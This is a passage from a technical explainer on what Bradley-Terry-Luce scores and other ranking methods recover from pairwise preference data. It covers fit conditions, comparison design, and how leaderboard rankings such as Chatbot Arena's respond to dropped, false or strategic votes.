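Comparing utilities between people raises a similar problem. Placing everyone on a 0-to-1 scale treats each person's range as equally important. Suppose one person's full range may be worth up to five times another's, and the pairwise comparisons don't reveal whose is larger. In the worst case, the minority in the coin-flip population has the larger range, which multiplies the distortion factor by 5, to 12.7 at β = 5. If these differences have no limit, no guarantee about average utility is possible, and only the first two guarantees in the opening table remain.

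### What a fitted reward represents

Developers usually fit BTL scores without checking whether any scores could reproduce the win rates. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give an exact condition. BTL scores can reproduce the win rates if and only if every option x has a positive number h(x) such that, for every compared pair,

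p(x, y)/p(y, x) = h(x)/h(y).

The score of x is then log h(x). Equivalently, the product of the odds around every cycle of compared options must be 1.

The condition depends only on pooled win rates, so we can apply it to mixed populations. The population for which the Borda rule gave the wrong result fails the condition. In that population, b narrowly beats a, c narrowly beats b, and a beats c in 57.7% of comparisons, so the odds around the cycle multiply to about 1.41.

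A population can fail the test even when all its members rank the options in the same order. Suppose β = 5, half the population values a, b and c at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the other half values them at 1, 0.5 and 0. Then a beats b in 77.3% of comparisons, and b beats c equally often. Under BTL, a would then have to beat c in 92.1% of comparisons, but it does so in only 86.2%.

A mixed population can also pass the test and still produce misleading scores. In the coin-flip population, all the odds are 1, so equal scores reproduce every win rate, even though one option is far better than the rest. A good fit therefore doesn't show that people have the same utilities, or that the scores measure average utility.

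Pukdee and colleagues show that when no scores fit exactly, the MLE with unlimited data minimises the average KL divergence between the true and fitted win probabilities, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. In the example where everyone agrees on the order, sampling all three pairs equally gives fitted win rates of 74.3% for a over b and 89.3% for a over c. If people compared a with c only very rarely, the fit would match the other two pairs and put a over c at nearly 92.1%. When the odds condition holds, how often each pair is compared doesn't affect the fit, as long as the comparisons connect all the options.

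Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by shifting win probabilities away from the BTL model without changing the closest BTL scores. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, so the fit approached the predicted target. The average error in the win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the BTL model was correct, this error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

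The condition always holds when the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. BTL scores then fit exactly, and an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the preferred source produces it and how often the rejected source does. An answer that the preferred source gives 20% of the time and the rejected source gives 10% of the time scores ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. If the answers aren't independent, for example because someone wrote the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the BTL model may be wrong, but it isn't necessarily.

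Because the fit is weighted toward the pairs in the data, it may transfer poorly to other pairs. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general-purpose answers from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset they describe as focused on safety. They attribute the difference partly to the HH-RLHF comparisons containing little information about the distinctions that matter in the test.

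### Keeping only the order

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) assumes a ranking but no specific curve. If i ranks above j and j ranks above k, then i must beat k at least as often as i beats j, and at least as often as j beats k. Any population that agrees on the order satisfies SST, however much people differ in β, in the strength of their preferences, or in the link. The last example with a, b and c therefore satisfies SST, although it violates BTL.

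This flexibility makes the choice of pairs much more important. In *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) study how well one can estimate the whole table of win probabilities when people compare only some pairs. Their main example is noisy sorting, a special case of SST in which the higher-ranked of two options wins with probability 1/2 + λ, however far apart they are in the ranking.

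Suppose people compare one option with each of nine others, as in the star design from the section on shared utilities. If the central option is the worst, all nine others beat it equally often, so we couldn't rank them even with unlimited data. Under BTL, the better options would beat it more often, so the same design would reveal every score.

An adversary can use the same trick with any set of options that people never compare with each other, by ranking them all above the rest. If the largest such set contains α of the n options, every method has a worst-case mean squared error of at least α(α − 1)/(4n²). For the star with ten options, this bound is 0.18, or a typical error of about 42 percentage points per win probability. In a chain, every second option can be taken to form such a set, so the error doesn't vanish there either. It also persists if the options form two large groups with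 no comparisons between them, because the adversary can rank either group first.

Randomly assigning options to positions in the design removes much of the problem. Each option then faces a random sample of opponents, so its share of wins estimates its average win rate, and under noisy sorting these averages reveal the ranking. Pananjady and colleagues rank options by this share and then estimate λ. The mean squared error is at most of order

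(1/n) × (sum over options of 1/√d),

where d is an option's number of opponents. For general SST, they prove the same rate with two independent random assignments. The method groups options with similar shares of wins, averages the answers between groups, and adjusts the result to fit the estimated ranking.

This works even if the options are split into two groups and people never compare options from different groups. Random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of options, so an option that wins 80% of comparisons in its own group probably ranks near the top overall. With 1,000 options in two groups of 500, and every pair within each group compared, the bound is about 0.045, ignoring constants. BTL estimation doesn't use the random assignment, and it can't place the two groups on one scale.

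Random assignment isn't enough for every design. In stars, chains and cycles, most options have only one or two opponents, and Pananjady and colleagues prove that no method's error vanishes as n grows if each pair gets one comparison. Many comparisons in total aren't enough either. If half the options form a fully compared group and the other half a chain, the total grows like n², but the bound stays constant because options in the chain still have few opponents.

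When people compare all pairs, the best possible error under SST is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The method known to achieve it was too slow for large problems, and the fast method above achieved only 1/√n. Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright improved the rate for fast methods to n^(−3/4) in 2018. Heckel and colleagues studied systems that choose which pairs to compare as they learn, and proved in 2019 that ranking options by average win rate needs no assumption like BTL or SST. If win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, assuming BTL reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

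### Dropped, corrupted and strategic answers

A ranking can also depend on a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest sets of votes whose removal changes the top of a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes (0.003% of the data) changed the top-ranked model.

Testing every subset of votes would take too long, so the method approximates how much each vote affects the score gap between two models. It then removes the most influential votes, which may involve other models, and refits the scores exactly. Every reversal it reports is therefore real, but it can miss others. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

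Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written questions, were more robust than those from Chatbot Arena. Neither human votes nor judgements by language models produced consistently more robust rankings.

Such reversals happen most easily when two models are nearly tied. If A won 501 of 1,000 direct comparisons with B, removing three of A's wins would put B ahead. But the estimated score gap was only 0.004, with a standard error of 0.063, so even before the removal we couldn't tell which model was better. Removing votes also doesn't test whether two nearly tied models differ greatly in average utility.

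Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few hundred false votes changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. For the maximal lottery, the finite-sample bound from the section on differing preferences also limits the damage from false votes. If an attacker replaces a share ε of the answers for every pair, each win rate changes by at most ε, and the guaranteed average utility falls by at most 4ε/β. With 1% of answers replaced and β = 5, the loss is at most 0.008.

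This limit is much weaker if the attacker can concentrate on one option. With 100 options and all pairs equally common, only 2% of comparisons involve the best option. An attacker who controls 1% of all answers could replace half of the answers about that option and lower its win rates by up to 50 percentage points. The bound would then guarantee nothing at β = 5.

The same limits apply when people answer strategically, because the bound doesn't depend on why an answer is false. People can gain from such answers under the maximal lottery. In the earlier cycle of three options, B has a 50% chance of being picked. If some of B's supporters falsely choose C over A and raise C's win rate over A from 65% to 70%, B's chance rises to 57%.
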